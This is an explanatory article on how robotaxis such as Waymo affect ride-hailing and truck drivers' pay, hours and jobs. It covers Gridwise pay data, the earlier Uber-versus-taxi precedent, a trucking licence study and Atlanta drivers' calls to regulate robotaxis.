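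A study of about 14 million robotaxi trips in California found that 54 per cent of miles carried a passenger (Levinson, 2026, in *Findings Press*). Press coverage described this as no better than ordinary taxis. Waymo bears the whole cost of its empty miles, whereas an Uber driver supplies the car and bears most of the cost of driving to the next passenger. A platform like Uber can also call on more drivers at busy times, such as Friday nights, without paying for their cars when demand is low. Researchers at the University of Maryland who compared the two business models concluded that services like Uber remain attractive to investors and passengers for now (Maryland Smith, 2026).

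S&P Global's projections suggest that driverless ride-hailing will need fares near $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with about $3.25 with human drivers, according to a press release from Gridwise (2026), a company that collects data from drivers. At $1 a mile, the average Waymo ride would bring in $4.25. The cost of the $100,000 car would take $2.30 of that, leaving less than $2 for electricity, cleaning, insurance, repairs and remote staff over more than eight miles of driving. Fares that low would require cheaper cars, fewer empty miles or both.

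### Drivers' pay up to the end of 2025

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Gridwise. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reports these changes between July 2024 and July 2025:

| Area | Hourly pay | Share of drivers' time spent with a passenger |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% |
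| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% |
| United States | +1.0% | −2.9% |

Pay fell in all four robotaxi cities and rose nationally, as one would expect if the cars were taking work from drivers. The second column fits that explanation less well, because drivers who lose passengers to robotaxis should spend more time waiting, but in Austin and Phoenix they spent less. Austin also had only about 100 Waymos, which seems too few to cut every driver's hourly pay by 5 per cent. Some experienced drivers there told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent since the cars arrived. Those drivers may work in the areas where Waymo is busiest, but the average driver lost much less.

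Part of the July decline in Los Angeles could have had nothing to do with robotaxis. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that protests in the city depressed Waymo's ridership from that summer until September 2025, and they may well have reduced Uber ridership too.

Platforms were also cutting drivers' bonuses and other incentives. Per trip, these fell by 47 per cent nationally and by more than 64 per cent in Los Angeles and Phoenix. Robotaxis could have contributed, since platforms have little reason to offer extra pay when they can meet demand without it, but in Austin incentives fell by less than the national average.

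Gridwise's next report covered data up to the end of 2025 and added Atlanta. Trips per hour fell by 5.3 per cent in the five robotaxi cities, compared with 2.6 per cent nationally, and by nearly 10 per cent in Los Angeles. Hourly pay rose about 2 per cent nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Quartz notes that pay per trip rose in most of the cities, so drivers earned slightly more from each ride but completed fewer rides per hour.

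### The mixed figures for 2026

Gridwise's latest update, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024. The share of the fare kept by platforms fell by 17.6 per cent in the five cities but rose by 6.9 per cent nationally. The largest change was in San Francisco, where the platform's typical cut fell from 19 to 10.2 per cent, or from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, while the median price stayed at $16.95. Drivers there earned 16 per cent more per quarter.

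Waymo's market share alone can't explain why Uber and Lyft's cut fell so sharply in San Francisco. Waymo had the same 15 per cent of bookings in Los Angeles, where the platforms' cut fell by only 3.3 per cent. This casts doubt on one explanation for the fall, that competition from Waymo stopped Uber and Lyft from raising prices, so they took less to keep their drivers.

Higher quarterly earnings don't necessarily mean higher hourly pay. If a driver's hourly pay fell by 5 per cent, working 22 per cent more hours would still raise quarterly earnings by 16 per cent. Average quarterly earnings would also rise if occasional drivers quit. Pay was rising elsewhere too. Gridwise put the national average at a record $15.78 a trip in the second quarter, up 7.6 per cent in a year.

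Los Angeles looks worse for drivers than San Francisco. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports Gridwise's finding that Los Angeles drivers have worked less, and earned less overall, since Waymo arrived. Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors.

It is unclear how many Waymo rides would otherwise have gone to drivers. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026 for 268 Uber customers who took up Waymo in between and 9,493 who never used it. Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent in the first group and 13.2 per cent in the second, so the new Waymo users mostly seem to have added its rides to the ones they already took. But they were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing, and they may have tried Waymo because they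 were about to travel more. In that case, their Uber trips might have risen without Waymo.

### Fewer recruits and a driver shortage

Pay per driver can hold up while the total work for drivers shrinks. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in June 2026 that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo's cars are available through Uber's app, partly to protect the earnings of existing drivers. He also said drivers in those cities were "making more money", according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

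If robotaxis took a tenth of the trips and Uber let its number of drivers fall by a tenth, the remaining drivers would earn as much as before. The loss would fall on people who wanted to start driving and couldn't, so surveys of current drivers' pay would not show it. Similarly, if Amazon avoids the warehouse hires it hopes to avoid, the loss will fall on people who would otherwise have got those jobs.

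Uber has too few drivers nationally. PYMNTS's *Uber Battles Driver Shortage as Gross Bookings Jump 20%* (2026) reports that the shortage kept the company from fully meeting strong demand in the third quarter. This is hard to reconcile with mass displacement, but drivers in a few cities could still have too little work.

The Economist reported that employment in San Francisco's taxi and limousine industry grew in 2024, while Waymo was expanding there. This counts against the idea that robotaxis destroy driving jobs as soon as they appear. But these are payroll figures, which leave out nearly all Uber and Lyft drivers. The evidence is also old, because Waymo's fleet has more than doubled since May 2025.

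### What happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived

Uber's expansion is the best-studied precedent. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) linked tax and employment records for self-employed taxi and limousine drivers between 2010 and 2016. Because Uber reached cities in different years, the study could compare drivers in cities that already had it with drivers in cities that didn't yet.

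Established drivers became more likely to leave the trade with each year Uber was present, and few of those who left took other jobs. All the increase came from people who earned less than $12,000 a year from driving. Four years after Uber arrived in unregulated taxi markets, higher-earning drivers were losing about $1,200 a year and lower-earning drivers about $600. In more regulated markets, higher earners lost a third as much and lower earners lost nothing, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a summary of a research paper. Taxi drivers in New York, which regulates taxis very strictly, seem to have earned slightly more.

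An earlier Oxford study, described by Fortune (2017), found that Uber's arrival cut the earnings of employed taxi drivers by as much as 10 per cent while the number of driving jobs grew.

That growth is the main reason the precedent may be too optimistic. Uber replaced some drivers with many more drivers. The number of self-employed people and tiny firms in the trade rose from just over 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.3 million in 2019. A robotaxi takes a trip without creating work for another driver. If robotaxis repeat any of this pattern, it will most likely be that part-time drivers with low earnings quietly leave first, while people who depend on driving for most of their income stay and earn less.

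UCLA Anderson Review describes a simulation of a ride-hailing platform with both human-driven and driverless cars. The platform gives the best trips to its driverless cars, so human drivers earn less and some leave. When too many passengers can't get a ride, it sends more trips to the remaining drivers to slow their departure. Once it has enough driverless cars, it stops using drivers altogether. A fleet of 13,000 human-driven cars served 93 per cent of requests and 9,000 driverless cars served 84 per cent, so the platform could prefer the driverless fleet even though more passengers went without a ride. Uber won't necessarily behave like this, but the model shows how drivers' pay could recover for a while before driverless cars replace them.

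### Truck drivers who leave before the trucks arrive

The strongest causal study of robotaxis and work concerns truck drivers, whose jobs the cars can't do. Salman (2025), in *End of the Road?*, asked whether people avoid trucking because they expect machines to take it over. In the paper's simple model, a truck driver stays in the job if:

truck pay ÷ (r + δ) ≥ other pay ÷ r − c

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the perceived yearly risk of displacement, and c is the cost of changing occupation. Suppose trucking pays $55,000 a year, another job pays $50,000 and the interest rate is 5 per cent. With no perceived risk, trucking is worth $1.1 million over an endless career and the other job $1 million. A perceived risk of 1 per cent a year cuts the value of trucking to about $917,000, so someone choosing a first job prefers the other job. A driver who would lose $100,000 by switching stays,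 since the other job is worth only $900,000 to them.

Salman used licence records to test this. In California, the share of people with a commercial driving licence fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in postcodes where Waymo operated, compared with others in the same county. But Waymo chose those places, and truckers might have been leaving them anyway as rents rose. So Salman also looked at New York State, which had no robotaxi service, and used Facebook data to measure how many friends people in each postcode had in robotaxi areas. The share of licence holders fell more in postcodes with more of these friendships, by 0.23 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the average share, for each standard deviation.

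The fall was larger among young people, as the model predicts, and didn't appear among bus drivers or local delivery drivers. Having friends in cities without robotaxis had no significant effect. These checks make it harder to attribute the fall to general economic change, although ties to San Francisco may still be correlated with other things that draw people away from trucking. Salman's extrapolation to about 180,000 fewer truck drivers nationally is much less certain, because it applies a difference between postcodes to the whole country. If some people avoid trucking, wages should rise and attract others.

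The drivers who stayed worked longer hours and earned more, but took out fewer mortgages. So expecting automation can change who does a job and how they plan their lives, even where machines have not replaced anyone. That expectation may also speed up automation, since a shortage of truckers makes driverless trucks a better investment.

### Drivers' protests and the limits they want

Ride-hailing drivers have no contract with Waymo and, unlike dockworkers, can't bargain over its machines, so they have turned to politicians. Drivers in Atlanta rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition to regulate Waymo's vehicles, as 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026) reported. In August the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and grants. The union also wants caps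 on the number of robotaxis, more public data and a ban on airport pickups.

The union told the council that its members were earning less and waiting longer, but it has no combined figures, only stories and screenshots that drivers share. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, acknowledged that petrol, insurance and maintenance costs could also be to blame.

The fee would currently raise only about $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year if Atlanta's roughly 200 Waymos each gave 24 rides a day. Waymo has offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers, and Uber says it supports a transition plan. A cap would do more to protect drivers' work, judging by what happened to taxi drivers in tightly regulated cities, but passengers would have fewer cars to choose from. Atlanta may not be able to impose a cap, because Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles and some of the union's demands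 need action by the state. California's regulator, meanwhile, approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties in August 2026.
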